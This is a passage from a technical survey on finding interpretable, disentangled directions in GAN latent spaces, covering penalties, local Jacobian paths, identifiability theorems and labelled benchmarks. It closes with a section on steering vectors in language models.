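The two penalties also combine values across pixels differently. If a white square can move horizontally and vertically on a black background, a pixel just beyond its top right corner stays black when the square moves only right or only up, but turns white when it does both. The mixed derivatives near the corners are therefore not zero, so the Hessian Penalty counts against these two factors even though people would consider them separate. Wei and colleagues' penalty first adds the products of the derivatives over all pixels, so positive and negative products can cancel. They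 cancel exactly for an upright square because of its symmetry, but generally not for a slanted ellipse.

Wei and colleagues compared the penalties on Progressive GANs with 12 latent coordinates, using the same prediction score as in their test of SeFa.

| Images | Training | Path length (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Prediction score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | No penalty | 3154.1 | 10.8 | 15.5 |
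| Shoes | Hessian Penalty | 554.1 | 17.3 | 28.6 |
| Shoes | Perpendicular columns | 236.7 | 16.1 | 32.3 |
| One object | No penalty | 64.5 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| One object | Hessian Penalty | 39.7 | 6.1 | 71.3 |
| One object | Perpendicular columns | 6.7 | 4.9 | 76.9 |
| Two objects | No penalty | 84.4 | 5.5 | 25.5 |
| Two objects | Hessian Penalty | 74.7 | 7.1 | 42.9 |
| Two objects | Perpendicular columns | 10.4 | 10.7 | 48.8 |

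Both penalties raised the prediction score on every dataset and made the FID worse. Perpendicular columns gave the highest scores, but coordinates can score well by being easy to distinguish, even if they mix attributes. The shorter paths are also ambiguous evidence, because a generator can lower either penalty by responding less to its code.

In pictures from a simpler dataset of moving shapes, the Hessian Penalty mixed position with rotation and size with shape, while perpendicular columns separated all five factors. This supports the argument about pixels.

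Making the Jacobian's columns perpendicular does not in general push the mixed second derivatives towards zero, although Wei and colleagues argue that their penalty does both. For example, the map from a distance r and an angle θ to the point (r cos θ, r sin θ) has a Jacobian with perpendicular columns everywhere, but its mixed derivative is never zero because the direction of a step in r depends on θ.

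The same point can also have horizontal and vertical coordinates, whose columns are perpendicular too, so perpendicular columns alone are not enough to identify which pair contains the true factors. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) discusses this problem for the position of a ball on a field, and adds conditions to single out one description. One of its theorems, for independent factors, allows at most one factor to be Gaussian, whereas the coordinates of a GAN's z are usually all Gaussian.

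### Why one direction may not suit every image

GANSpace, SeFa and the fixed-direction version of LatentCLR edit an attribute by adding the same vector to every latent code. This works only if the attribute changes along the same direction throughout the latent space.

In a latent space with two coordinates, the angle around the origin might set a person's age and the distance from the origin their hair length. At the code (1, 0), a small step along (0, 1) makes the person older. At the code (0, 1), the same step lengthens the hair and leaves the age unchanged. Each factor has a clear direction at every code, but no single vector controls age everywhere.

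How serious this is depends on the generator and the latent space. Wang and Ponce's measurements support using fixed directions, especially in W, but the two researchers compared only the size of the effects. A direction can have equally large effects on two images but change different attributes in each.

### Directions computed at each code

In *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018) computed new directions at each latent code. They used the singular vectors of the generator's Jacobian, which are the perpendicular latent directions that change the image most. To trace a path, their program takes a small step along one of these vectors, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats. A singular vector can point either way, so the program reverses it if it would send the path backwards. The program can also average successive directions to smooth the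 path.

In a GAN trained on bedrooms, one such path smoothly changed the camera angle while keeping the contents of the room the same. In a face generator, most short stretches of a path changed only one or two attributes.

But these paths had no consistent effect. Following the strongest singular vector from four different faces changed head direction in one, gender in another, hair length in the third and hair colour in the fourth. The effect could also change along a single path. In a generator of simple shapes, one path shrank a square, turned it into a heart, enlarged it and then began to rotate it. A local direction can therefore edit one image cleanly without providing a reusable control for age or pose.

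Ramesh and colleagues responded by training the generator to align its strongest singular vectors with the coordinate axes, so that straight paths could replace the curves. On the simple shapes, the resulting generator scored 92.34 out of 100 in a test of whether a classifier could identify which known factor had changed. PCA scored 84.90, and β-VAE, a variational autoencoder designed for disentanglement, scored 99.23. On faces, some attributes changed with more than one coordinate. In one generator, three neighbouring coordinates all changed how dark the hair was.

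*Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) applies a similar local approach to StyleGAN's W. It uses the mapping network's Jacobian to find the directions in which w can move when z changes slightly. These directions vary across W, which the paper takes as evidence that the space is warped as a whole. Large edits in the local directions were more stable than those from GANSpace and SeFa, as were large edits that followed curves by updating the directions along the way. This is plausibly because the edits stay close to codes that the mapping network can produce. However, their stability does not show that each edit changes only one attribute.

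Local directions can also help keep the rest of an image unchanged. In *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a network that identifies facial regions to look for directions in StyleGAN2 that change the mouth but have almost no effect elsewhere. In their sample pictures, this stopped an edit from also changing the colour of the face. When they changed the outline of the face, each extra restriction removed side effects but also made the edit weaker. The method needs trained face-analysis networks, so it is only partly unsupervised.

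### Learned curves and their cost

WarpedGANSpace (2021), the curved extension of Voynov and Babenko's method, moves codes along the gradients of learned functions. *ContraCLIP* gives the formula for each function as

f(z) = Σ [exp(−γᵢ‖z − qᵢ‖²) − exp(−γᵢ‖z + qᵢ‖²)],

where training adjusts the points qᵢ and the widths, set by γᵢ.

For a single term with q = (1, 0) and γ = 1, the gradient at (0, 0) points along (1, 0). At (1, 1), it points almost straight down, along (0.04, −1). Each function covers the whole latent space, so the user doesn't have to interpret every path separately, as they would with Ramesh and colleagues' curves.

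The survey *3D GANs and Latent Space* (2023) describes another kind of curve, based on Rayleigh eigendirections, that bends to keep changes in different image features orthogonal.

Curved edits are harder to combine than fixed directions because their order can matter. Adding 2n₁ and 3n₂ gives the same code in either order, but the direction of a curved edit depends on where the previous edit ended, so ageing a face and then turning it may give a different result from turning it first. Paths that follow the Jacobian also require a new calculation at every step, whereas GANSpace and SeFa need only a stored vector.

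More flexible paths do not always produce better images. When Jahanian and colleagues trained straight and curved paths in BigGAN's latent space to zoom images, the straight ones fell short of the requested zoom but kept the images more realistic. They suggest that requiring a straight path acts as regularization that suits how the latent space is organised.

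## Have the true factors been found? Theory and tests with labels

The methods described so far choose directions using a proxy for what people want, such as how widely the latent codes spread along a direction or whether a network can tell the directions' effects apart. Sample pictures can show that a direction has a meaning, but not that it is one of the true factors of variation in the photographs. A theorem shows that no method can establish this from unlabelled images without further assumptions.

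### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, considered data that depend on at least two independent factors z₁, …, z_d. They proved that there are infinitely many invertible functions f with both of these properties:

- The vector f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
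- Every coordinate of f(z) changes with every coordinate of z, almost everywhere.

The simplest case is a rotated Gaussian. Suppose a face generator g has two independent standard Gaussian factors, age z₁ and hair length z₂. Now define

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2,

which turns the axes by 45 degrees. The density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the origin, so a and b are also independent standard Gaussians. A second generator could take a and b as its factors, compute z₁ = (a − b)/√2 and z₂ = (a + b)/√2, and pass these to g. It would make every face with the same probability as the first generator, but each of its factors mixes age with hair length. A method that sees only the faces must give the same answer in both cases, and axes that are right for one generator are wrong for the other. More data would not help.

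The theorem also covers distributions that change when rotated. If both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, we can convert each to a standard Gaussian variable, rotate the pair as above, and convert back. The point (0.5, 0.9) becomes (0, 1.28), then (0.91, 0.91), then (0.82, 0.82). The new coordinates are still uniform and independent, but each depends on both of the old ones.

The theorem still applies to GANSpace and SeFa, even though they analyse a generator instead of a set of images. The generator learned from unlabelled images, so training and search together form one unsupervised method. If the result matches the true factors, it does so because assumptions built into the architecture, the training or the search suit the data.

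Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that the task can be done in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem ignores any structure that real data may have, and that some models may naturally settle on the true factors. But their experiments, which tested variational autoencoders (VAEs) and not GANs, were discouraging. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the regularization strength seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

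Training can favour one solution over another, as a small experiment illustrates. In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) took two Gaussian factors and twisted the plane, rotating each point by an angle that depended on its distance from the centre. This leaves the distribution almost unchanged. They then started a VAE from the exact solution, including the twist, and training changed this to a plain rotation. The VAE's bias towards simple functions had removed the twist, even though it was part of the true solution. Without a twist, this bias would still have left the rotation undetermined.

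### When isometry and independence suffice

*When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) proves that two assumptions are enough for disentanglement without labels, each removing one kind of ambiguity. The first is local isometry, meaning JᵀJ = I at every code. The second is that the factors are independent and sufficiently non-Gaussian.

Local isometry rules out curved changes of coordinates. If two sets of coordinates both preserve small distances, then so does the map between them, and such a map between connected regions of flat space can only shift, rotate or reflect. Horan and colleagues used an existing algorithm, Hessian eigenmaps, to find such coordinates from images. The algorithm finds each image's nearest neighbours and applies PCA to them to get flat local coordinates. It then solves an eigenvector problem to find coordinates for the whole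 collection that are as nearly linear as possible in every local group. With unlimited data, the result is Az + b, where A is an unknown matrix.

Independent component analysis (ICA) then removes A by looking for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. This works because mixtures of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

Horan and colleagues demonstrated the two steps on pictures of a white square at random positions on a black background. Hessian eigenmaps recovered a skewed version of the plane of positions, and ICA turned it into horizontal and vertical position. The theorem also allows the isometric coordinates to be a linear mixture of the factors, and each factor to be stretched unevenly first, for instance by a logarithm.

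PCA could not replace ICA here. Hessian eigenmaps return perpendicular eigenvectors of equal length, so the resulting coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance in every direction, and PCA cannot rank them. For example, if two independent factors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the variance is ⅓ along every direction in the plane. But the fourth moment divided by the squared variance is 1.8 along each factor and 2.4 along the diagonal between them, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. ICA picks the factors over the diagonal because they are further from Gaussian.

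GANSpace applies PCA directly to the codes w, without this equalising step. PCA would find the right axes only if the factors had perpendicular directions in W and different variances. ICA does not require either condition if the factors are independent and non-Gaussian.

Simon and colleagues divide the problem similarly. They describe perpendicular Jacobian columns as a local version of PCA, which statistical independence extends to ICA. Their result relies on assumptions that the impossibility theorem does not make, so it does not contradict the theorem, although they present it as a direct challenge.

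### A test on StyleGAN2 images

Horan and colleagues tested their method on images from StyleGAN2. For each of eight collections, they chose two GANSpace components with a clear meaning, such as the pose and colour of a cat. They drew positions along both components from a uniform distribution, fixed all the others at zero, and generated 3,000 images, which were the algorithm's only input.

They measured the mean correlation between each recovered coordinate and its matching factor. On one set of cats, their method scored 0.97, while an autoencoder designed to find compact codes scored 0.39. The method did well on all eight collections and took seconds, whereas training an autoencoder took over an hour.

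This is good evidence that small two-dimensional slices of W are close enough to isometric for the method to work. But the "true" factors in this test were principal components of W, which Horan and colleagues sampled so that they would be independent and non-Gaussian. The test shows that the method can recover the GANSpace axes from images, but it doesn't show that those axes are the factors of the original photographs.

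The sampling was also very dense, with 3,000 images for two factors, or about 55 positions along each axis. Ten factors at the same density would need 55¹⁰ images, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁷. Horan and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind can give misleading results when samples are sparse.

### Do the assumptions hold for StyleGAN2?

The path length regularizer pushes StyleGAN2 towards isometry, but measured Jacobians remain far from it. Buchholz and Schölkopf show that a near miss need not be fatal. They measure the distance Θ between a generator and an isometry by how far its Jacobian, and the inverse of its Jacobian, are from the nearest rotation across the latent space. In an informal version of their result, some estimate of the factors has a mean correlation with the true ones of at least

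1 − CΘ²,

where C does not depend on the generator. If this guarantee were 0.98 for one generator, it would be 0.92 for another with twice the distance. Many other theorems about recovering factors do not degrade so gently, because they rest on classes of functions that can imitate a wrong solution as closely as one likes.

The guarantee is probably of little use for all of W. Some directions in StyleGAN2 have almost no visible effect, so the inverse of the Jacobian is very large along them, and so is Θ. If CΘ² exceeds 1, the bound gives no guarantee. The bound could still be useful when restricted to directions that do affect the image.

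Even with a perfect isometry, ICA can recover the factors that people care about only if the isometric coordinates are a linear mixture of those factors, each stretched if necessary. Suppose a lamp's position on a ceiling determines the image, and equal movements of the lamp cause equal changes in the pixels. If someone regards the lamp's distance from the centre and its compass direction as the true factors, ICA cannot recover them, because no linear mixture of the two gives the lamp's position.

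Whether the factors are non-Gaussian is harder to judge. Karras and colleagues designed W so that its distribution need not be Gaussian, but Härkönen and colleagues found it close to Gaussian, with some asymmetry, along its principal components. That would make ICA unreliable with a limited sample. However, the components might look nearly Gaussian because they are mixtures of non-Gaussian factors. In the example of two uniform factors, mixing them equally shrinks the gap between the kurtosis and the Gaussian value of 3 from 1.2 to 0.6, and mixing ten would shrink it to 0.12.

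Many real attributes, such as age and wearing glasses, are not statistically independent. ICA looks for independent coordinates, so it cannot return two correlated attributes unchanged. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) avoids assuming statistical independence by placing conditions on how the factors act in the generator, such as perpendicular Jacobian columns, rather than on how often they occur together. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) calls the linear model behind ICA unrealistic for collections such as ImageNet, and treats disentanglement as a local question about how one image can vary. It drops the requirement that a single set of coordinates describe all images.

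So StyleGAN2 meets none of the conditions exactly, and the theorem does not guarantee that the directions found in it match real factors. Testing whether they do requires labels.

### Synthetic images with known factors

Computer-drawn images allow an exact test, because the program that draws them records every factor. *Semi-Supervised StyleGAN for Disentanglement Learning* (Nie, Karras and colleagues, 2020) introduced Isaac3D for this purpose. Its 737,280 images show a robot arm holding an object in a kitchen and vary in nine factors, including the object's shape, size and colour, the camera height and the two movements of the arm.

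Their unlabelled model was not a plain StyleGAN. Besides z, the mapping network received a factor code c, with one number for each factor, and a second network E had to recover c from the image. The extra loss was

‖E(G(c, z)) − c‖.

This rewards the generator for making every entry of c visible, but does not determine which entry should control which factor.

Nie and colleagues scored the result by the mutual information gap. The gap for a factor is the difference between the amounts of information that the two most informative coordinates carry about it, divided by the factor's entropy. For example, a factor with eight equally likely values has an entropy of 3 bits. If the most informative coordinate carries 1.8 bits about it and the next carries 0.6, the gap is (1.8 − 0.6) / 3 = 0.4, out of a maximum of 1.

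Khrulkov and colleagues used the same images and score in their tests of a plain StyleGAN2. They also tried their own method, DeepSpectral, which takes the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian of a deeper layer at one fixed code. All the models below worked without labels on images of 128 × 128 pixels.

| Model | Coordinates | Gap on Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|
| Plain StyleGAN2 | Voynov and Babenko's directions | 0.140 |
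| Plain StyleGAN2 | GANSpace | 0.190 |
| Plain StyleGAN2 | DeepSpectral | 0.352 |
| Plain StyleGAN2 | SeFa | 0.448 |
| StyleGAN with extra loss, large | Factor code | 0.328 |
| StyleGAN with extra loss, small | Factor code | 0.404 |
| InfoGAN-CR, another GAN | Factor code | 0.342 |
| FactorVAE, the best of three VAEs | Latent code | 0.245 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that StyleGAN's architecture encourages disentanglement more than the special losses of earlier models do. The comparison with the VAEs supports this conclusion, but the one with InfoGAN-CR is less clear, because InfoGAN-CR scored slightly higher than the large StyleGAN and the scores varied considerably between runs.

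Khrulkov and colleagues point out that SeFa's result suggests a special loss may be unnecessary. But the result comes from a single generator, and SeFa did much worse elsewhere, scoring 0.137 on drawings of cars and 0.198 on pictures of a toy robot arm. DeepSpectral was best on simple 3D shapes, at 0.398, and worst on the cars, at 0.098. No search method was reliably best, and a researcher without labels would not have known which to trust.

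All these scores are well below 1. The factors may be badly mixed, but the gap also penalises a factor that spreads over two coordinates. A hue that runs around the colour wheel would naturally do so, since a circle does not fit on a line. The scores for plain StyleGAN2 also reflect errors made by Khrulkov and colleagues' encoder.

### Adding a few labels

Labelling a small share of the images greatly improved the results. On Isaac3D, Nie and colleagues nearly matched a model trained on fully labelled data with labels for only 0.25 per cent of the images, or about 1,800. On Falcor3D, a second collection showing a living room with varied lighting and camera positions, they needed 2.5 per cent, or about 5,800. Labels also determine which coordinate represents which factor and what its values mean, so nobody has to name the directions afterwards.

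In the same experiments, the encoder and the generator differed in how well they separated factors. To score the generator, Nie and colleagues set the factor code, generated an image, and used a separate network trained on all the labels to predict the factors from the image. With labels for only 0.1 per cent of Isaac3D, the gap was 0.812 for the encoder and 0.965 for the generator. When they removed the loss term that makes the generator follow its factor code, the encoder still scored 0.719, but the generator fell to 0.130. An encoder can therefore score well even when the generator offers almost no control. Khrulkov and colleagues' scores come from an encoder, so they are only indirect evidence of how cleanly a direction edits an image.

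### Scores for Z, W and S

The true factors are unknown for photographs, so the labels have to come from classifiers. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman used 40 attribute classifiers to compare the latent spaces of a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. They generated 500,000 faces and kept the 31 attributes that were neither very rare nor nearly universal. For each attribute, they took the top and bottom 2 per cent of faces by classifier score and trained regressors on half of these to predict the attribute from the latent code.

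They computed three scores from the regressors. Disentanglement is high if each coordinate helps to predict only one attribute. Completeness is high if a single coordinate is enough to predict each attribute. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

| Space | Coordinates | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
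| S | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

In a second test, they compared S with W+, drawing w independently for each layer. S again scored higher on both disentanglement (0.63 against 0.54) and completeness (0.81 against 0.64). Sauer and colleagues' experience with edits in StyleGAN3 and StyleGAN-XL also supports this result.

W and S are almost equally informative, so they differ mainly in how the information lines up with their coordinates. The other two scores depend on the choice of axes, so rotating W could lower them without removing any attribute's straight direction. Each coordinate of S, or channel, scales one particular feature map, so the axes of S are not arbitrary in this way. The table therefore shows that single coordinates of S are better controls than those of W, but it does not show that W lacks good directions.

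Editing channels in S can also produce changes that no direction in W can. The styles are an affine function of w, so the codes w reach only a 512-dimensional slice of the 9,088-dimensional space S. Changing only one channel generally leads out of this slice. The clean edits in S are therefore evidence about how control over the image is divided among the synthesis network's feature maps, more than about W.

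When Wu and colleagues searched for codes that reproduce real photographs, S gave the most accurate copies and W the least accurate. But edits to the copies looked most natural in W and least natural in S, because a search in S can leave the slice and end at styles far from any used in training.

### Single channels for single attributes

Wu and colleagues found useful channels in two ways. The first was to look for channels that affect one region of the image. For each of 1,000 faces, they computed the gradient of the image with respect to every channel, which shows where the channel acts. They used a segmentation network to mark the hair, mouth and other regions, and recorded which region overlapped most with the gradient. They counted a channel as local if the same region had the most overlap for most faces, and did so at least twice as often as any other region.

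Of the 6,048 channels that act on feature maps in the face generator, 1,871 had a local effect. None of its other 3,040 channels, which control the conversion to colour, did. The car generator had 913 local channels and the bedroom generator had 421.

Separate local channels controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring. Wu and colleagues could recognise a meaning in four to ten of the ten most local channels for each region of the face. They made this judgement themselves.

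The second way starts from example images of one attribute, such as grey hair. For each channel, the program measures how many standard deviations each example lies from the average of all generated images. It then divides the mean of these differences by their spread among the examples. A channel with a mean difference of 3 and a spread of 0.5 scores 6, while one with a mean difference of 1 and a spread of 2 scores 0.5.

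With 1,000 examples per attribute, Wu and colleagues looked through the 30 highest-ranked channels and found at least one that controlled the attribute cleanly for 16 of 26 attributes. For 14 of the 16, the top-ranked channel worked. Channel 286 of layer 11 made hair grey, and channel 45 of layer 15 added lipstick. In tests on three attributes, with only 20 examples and a search restricted to channels that act in the right region, a working channel was among the top five more than 92 per cent of the time.

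The ten failures included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Wu and colleagues attribute them to correlations in the photographs. No channel controlled youth, but there were channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, which all go with age. This could also mean that "young" is a label for a group of visible changes rather than a single factor, in which case a method would be right not to find one direction for it.

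### What attribute classifiers miss

Wu and colleagues introduced a measure called attribute dependency to compare their edits with those from GANSpace and InterFaceGAN. They adjusted each edit until it changed the classifier's score for the target attribute by the same amount, then measured how much the scores for the other attributes changed. Earlier comparisons lacked this adjustment, so one method might have taken longer steps than another. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, editing a single channel changed the other attributes less than either of the other two methods did.

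The measure can be no more accurate than its classifiers, which were trained on photographs in which attributes are correlated. Wu and colleagues found that the lipstick classifier could miss strong lipstick on a man, and the grey-hair classifier could miss grey hair on a woman. They therefore used the change in a classifier's score instead of its yes-or-no output. They also repeated the measurement on pairs of images that differed only in the noise inputs, because even small changes in hair texture altered the scores.

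The scores for Z, W and S used the same kind of classifier without this protection. Choosing the most extreme 2 per cent of faces probably made the problem worse. If the classifier is most confident about lipstick on women, nearly all the lipstick examples will be women, and a channel that changes only gender will help to predict lipstick. A space could then score badly because it separates two attributes that the classifier confuses. The selection also removes the faces the classifier is unsure about, so an informativeness of 0.97 is weak evidence about them.

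Classifiers also miss changes to attributes they weren't trained to detect. An edit that reshapes the ears or alters the background counts as clean if no classifier covers ears or backgrounds. Averaging across attributes hides side effects too. If an edit changes one of 30 other attributes by 1.5 standard deviations and the rest not at all, the average change is 0.05 standard deviations. Wu and colleagues therefore also reported the largest change.

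Other kinds of network can detect some of what attribute classifiers miss. Li and colleagues used a facial landmark detector to find directions in StyleGAN2 that change the geometry of a face. To keep the face's colouring the same, they laid a triangular mesh over the landmarks and compared colours at points that move with the mesh, because comparing pixels at fixed positions would register a wider jaw as a change of skin colour along its edge. They describe some of the controls they found as previously unknown, though these too depend on what the detector can measure.

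### Describing directions in words

People can describe changes that no classifier was built to detect. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to say in their own words what changed between two images. They studied BigGAN trained on photographs of places, rather than StyleGAN.

They first looked for directions that make a limited number of noticeable changes. For a given code, their program searched for directions of length 1 that change the features of one chosen layer as little as possible. It repeated this for other layers, keeping the new directions perpendicular to those already found. This gave 20 directions for each of 64 codes. Annotators described the effect of each direction on a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and an outdoor market, writing 5,120 descriptions in total.

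The descriptions contained 2,800 distinct terms after cleaning, and only 122 of them appeared for all four kinds of scene. Among the terms used more than 20 times, 48 per cent were attributes such as "warmer", 32 per cent were objects, and 20 per cent concerned geometry. A typical description combined several changes, such as added snow, a bluer sky and a colder look. Isaac3D, by contrast, has nine recorded factors. Photographs of real scenes may have no short list of true factors to recover, and the factors people would list seem to depend on the kind of scene.

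Schwettmann and colleagues also collected ten descriptions for each of 600 directions from their own method, GANSpace and random choice. They compared the descriptions using BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. Agreement between annotators was 0.393 for their own directions, 0.375 for random ones and 0.343 for GANSpace's principal components. The differences are small, and random directions ranked first on a measure of shared wording. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that principal components match the changes people notice most.

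To get a direction for a single word, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that each annotated direction is roughly the sum of the directions for the words in its description:

d(tall red building) ≈ d(tall) + d(red) + d(building).

Linear regression over all the descriptions then gives one direction per word, including words such as "festive" for which nobody has a detector. These directions don't have to be perpendicular, and the directions that people annotate don't have to be disentangled beforehand. The method assumes that a word has the same effect wherever it appears, which is only approximately true, since "red" describes one colour in hair and another in brick.

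## Finding steering directions in language models without labels

Adding a suitable vector to a language model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, can make its text more positive or change the subject. Researchers call this a steering vector, and *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation* (2025) describes this kind of control as a constant shift of the activations. Many steering vectors come from labelled examples, as InterFaceGAN's directions for faces did. Researchers can also find directions with fewer labels or none by using principal components, singular vectors or training, and each of these approaches has a counterpart among the GAN methods.

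### The residual stream and labelled contrasts

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. Every layer reads these vectors, computes an update for each and adds it. The running total at a token is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and uses these scores to choose the next token. Steering replaces the residual stream h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the size of the change. This has the same form as the edit z + αn in a GAN. But h depends on the text and changes from layer to layer, whereas StyleGAN draws z at random and normally passes the same w to every layer.

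The usual way to get v is to subtract two averages. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, did this for ten properties of text. For sentiment, they ran 100 positive and 100 negative examples through a model, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each, and computed

v = (average h of the positive examples) − (average h of the negative examples).

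They then scaled v to length 1. This difference of means serves the same purpose as the hyperplane that InterFaceGAN fits between two groups of codes, but the two methods can give different directions. Suppose two Gaussian groups have centres that differ by (2, 2), and each has variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The difference of means points along (1, 1). The flat boundary that best separates the groups is perpendicular to (1, 4), because it relies more on the axis with less noise.

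A difference of means picks up everything that distinguishes the two sets of examples. For toxicity, Kim and Han took the positive examples from online comments and the negative ones from news articles, so their direction may partly separate comments from news. Similarly, an age direction in a GAN can also add glasses.

Labels collected for one model can sometimes be used for another. Kim and Han described each direction by its cosines with the activations from 300 fixed prompts, so they could compare models whose vectors have different sizes. Directions for the same property had an average cosine of 0.79 across the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, but only 0.19 between those four and Gemma. They also trained classifiers on all but one of the models and tested them on the remaining one. The classifiers scored a positive sentence above a negative one 88% of the time, averaged over the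 first four models, and 61% of the time for Gemma. A new model may therefore need no labels of its own, but people still have to name the property and label examples for the older models.

### A vector for every sentence

An early method found steering vectors by optimisation. *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) credits it with the first formal use of a learned steering vector. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for a vector that makes a fixed model write one given sentence. For a sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, their program starts from a random vector v and adjusts it by gradient descent to maximise

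Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, v),

the log probability that the model gives to the whole sentence when v is added to its activations. The closest GAN procedure is inversion, the search for a code that reproduces a given photograph.

They tested this on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, with sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia. They compared the model's output with the target by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that reaches 100 for an exact copy. Adding vectors after the attention step of layer 6 gave a BLEU of 100 when done at every token and 99.8 when done only at the first. Adding them at the input gave 33.99, and adding them just before the model's final scores gave 6.72.

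Reproducing a sentence exactly doesn't show that the vector has a meaning. A sentence of 40 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 takes at most about 625 bits to specify, and 768 numbers can hold far more than that. Subramani and colleagues report that their vectors rely on the model rather than simply storing the text. This is consistent with the poor result at the output, where hardly any of the model is left to process a vector of the same size.

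Their next experiment edited the sentiment of sentences. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant and business reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the vector of a new sentence. Adding 1.5 times the difference changed "the desserts were very bland" to "the desserts were very tasty". Subtracting 1.5 times the difference turned "the taste is excellent!" into a repetitive string about bitterness, while subtracting twice the difference produced "the taste is unpleasant". Radford and colleagues used the same arithmetic to turn faces.

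Subramani and colleagues' sentiment transfer is supervised in the same sense as InterFaceGAN, because computing the offset requires knowing which reviews are positive. They call it unsupervised because it isn't trained on pairs of negative sentences and their positive versions. With only ten labeled examples per class, it remained competitive with methods based on text autoencoders. Several methods borrowed from machine translation did much better.

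### Principal components of activations

GANSpace's first step, PCA on a large sample of internal codes, is easy to apply to a language model by running many texts through it, recording the residual stream at one layer and computing the principal components. Choosing the sample is harder than with a GAN, where sampling from the built-in distribution of codes covers what the generator normally makes. A language model's activations depend on the input texts, so the leading components describe how those texts differ. In a mixed collection, these components may reflect topic, language or length, and something like honesty may appear only in much later ones.

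Representation engineering (Zou et al., 2023) narrows the sample to pairs of prompts that differ mainly in the property of interest. It subtracts one prompt's activation from the other's and applies PCA to the differences. The subtraction cancels most of what the two prompts share.

The order of subtraction within each pair can change the first direction that PCA finds. Suppose two pairs of sentences give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first coordinate is sentiment and the second is something irrelevant. Ordinary PCA first subtracts the average difference, (3, 0), which removes the sentiment and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so its first component is the irrelevant axis. If the program skips this step, the matrix it analyses has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and the first component is sentiment. Reversing a random half of the pairs in a large set has nearly the same effect as skipping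 the step, because the average difference is then close to zero.

After such a reversal, the calculation no longer uses the labels that mark which member of a pair is positive, but the choice of pairs still determines which property it targets. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so someone needs at least one labelled example to tell which way is "more positive". Contrast prompts thus bring back much of the supervision that GANSpace avoids, because the user chooses the property in advance instead of naming a direction after seeing it.

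Cyberey, Ji and Evans reduce the need for labels further in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*. They adapt techniques from representation engineering to find a direction for gender, using probability weighting instead of labelled data. The user still has to choose the concept beforehand, which suits a study of bias but means the method can't find a property that nobody thought of.

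### Singular vectors of the weights

SeFa's counterpart needs no texts at all. Any weight matrix M is a sum of simple parts,

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the input lies along vᵢ, multiplies the result by the singular value σᵢ, and writes it along uᵢ. In a transformer, many matrices read from the residual stream or write to it, so their singular vectors are directions in it. SeFa users learn what a direction means by generating pictures. For a language model, it is quicker to multiply the singular vector by the matrix that normally produces the final token scores and read off the tokens with the highest scores.

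Two researchers tried this in 2022 on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. In one of its attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), one singular vector gave words about writing, another gave words about recordings, and a third gave words about social media. A vector and its negative could both have a meaning. In another head, one vector scored words for fire highly, and its negative scored words for ice highly. The first singular vector was usually uninformative, giving a list of very common words.

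They then judged 40 directions in each of the 24 MLPs (the parts of a layer that process each token separately), or 960 in total, which took about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its top tokens fitted one theme. The share of interpretable directions rose steadily with depth, and in the later layers most of the leading ones passed. As a control, they ran the same procedure on matrices of random numbers and saw no themes. The control is fair because the singular vectors of a random matrix are random directions, and the program scores them with the same trained vocabulary matrix. The study of SeFa's directions had no such control.

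The count is less certain than the existence of themes. The researchers set the threshold by eye, and when they had GPT-3 label the directions instead, its labels did not reproduce the peak in interpretability they had found among the middle singular vectors. A list of related tokens also doesn't show that the model uses the direction as the list suggests. The researchers tested this by deleting single components σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from the weights, which lowered the scores of related tokens more than those of others. But changing the model's final output was surprisingly hard, apparently because several layers do similar work.

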